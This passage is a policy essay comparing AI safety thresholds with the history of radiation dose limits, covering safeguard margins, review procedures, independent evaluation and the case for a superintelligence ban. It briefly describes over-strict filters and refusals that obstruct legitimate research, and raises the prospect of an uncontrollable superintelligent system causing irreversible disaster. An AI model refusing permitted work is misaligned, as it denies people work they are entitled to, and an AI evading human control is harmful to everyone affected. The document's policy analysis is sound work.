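However, a tenth as much radium in the body clearly does less harm, while nobody knows how much safer a model is if it was trained with a sixth of the compute. For AI, it probably makes more sense to build the margin into the burden of proof, so that a developer applies the stronger safeguards unless it has good evidence that a model is below the threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did this by allowing a model to keep the basic safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from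 the thresholds. Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra when it could not yet rule out the Critical rating.

Stricter safeguards also cause more false alarms. In biology especially, harmful and useful knowledge overlap. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A filter strict enough to stop every question about toxins would also obstruct such research. Similarly, a model that refuses to look for software flaws cannot help the people who want to fix them. A developer should therefore weigh blocked research and unfixed flaws when judging a safeguard, just as ALARA requires weighing the price of a shield.

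### Reviews and a duty below the threshold

Scheduled reviews would have helped with radiation, where the ICRP put off a cut in 1987 despite higher risk estimates. Anthropic has already revised its policy eight times in less than three years, so it would benefit more from reviews triggered by particular events, such as a model getting full marks on the hardest test or an incident showing that a rating was too low. Loosening a threshold should require a stricter procedure than tightening it, such as approval by an outside body before any model comes close to the threshold, when the company would have less to gain from the change.

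A duty modelled on ALARA would require developers to keep reducing risk even when a model is below every threshold. This has some appeal because evaluators are unsure where the thresholds lie and whether a model has crossed them. Most radiation workers were protected by low average doses rather than by the legal limit. But the NRC's objection to ALARA would be stronger for AI, because employers can at least calculate the cost per person-rem avoided, and AI developers have no equivalent calculation. A general duty to do whatever is reasonable could lead to prolonged disputes or excessive paperwork. A short list of inexpensive measures would be easier to enforce, such as keeping logs, limiting new users' access at first and releasing models in stages.

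### Who should set them

Anthropic itself argues that third parties should decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough. The radiation record supports this with a qualification, since the ICRP and NCRP were separate from employers but not from each other. Critics could challenge the limits largely because researchers published data on bomb survivors and nuclear workers.

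AI evaluators can publish much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a real concern if faster progress is itself the danger. But outsiders still have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing why METR reached it, much as readers of the 1956 genetics panel had to trust its assumption about thresholds. A government body with legal access to the data could check such findings without publishing the data, so independent access would be more valuable than another independent committee.

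### Prohibition until scientists agree

Some people want to go further than setting capability thresholds. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for building it.

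The radiation record is an argument against banning a technology while scientists still disagree about its risks. They have disagreed about small doses of radiation for most of a century, and banning X-rays until they agreed would have killed far more people than it saved. Lead shielding and crude limits prevented most of the severe injuries long before anyone could estimate the cancer risk. Anthropic's argument about competitors also applies, since a ban that binds only careful developers could leave the others ahead.

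But that argument depends on being able to correct mistakes. Doctors could keep using X-rays while they learned because no single error threatened everyone. If a superintelligent system could cause an irreversible disaster, the history of dose limits offers no precedent for learning as one goes. The letter's condition also doesn't require agreement about every small risk. Radiation experts never settled the effect of 1 mSv, but they agreed that an unshielded tube was dangerous and that lead made it much safer. AI researchers have not reached even that kind of agreement about how to control a system more capable than they are.

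Another test that could apply to AI is the ICRP's principle of justification. Shoe-fitting fluoroscopes failed it because customers gained so little from the exposure. Advanced AI could bring large benefits, so the same reasoning does not support a general ban. It could support banning particular uses or systems that add serious risk and offer little benefit beyond what safer ones provide.

Companies can also stop voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A release pause keeps new abilities away from outside attackers, but it does not by itself limit the company's own use of its models for AI research. Anthropic had said 20 days earlier that it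 had met the threshold covering that use.
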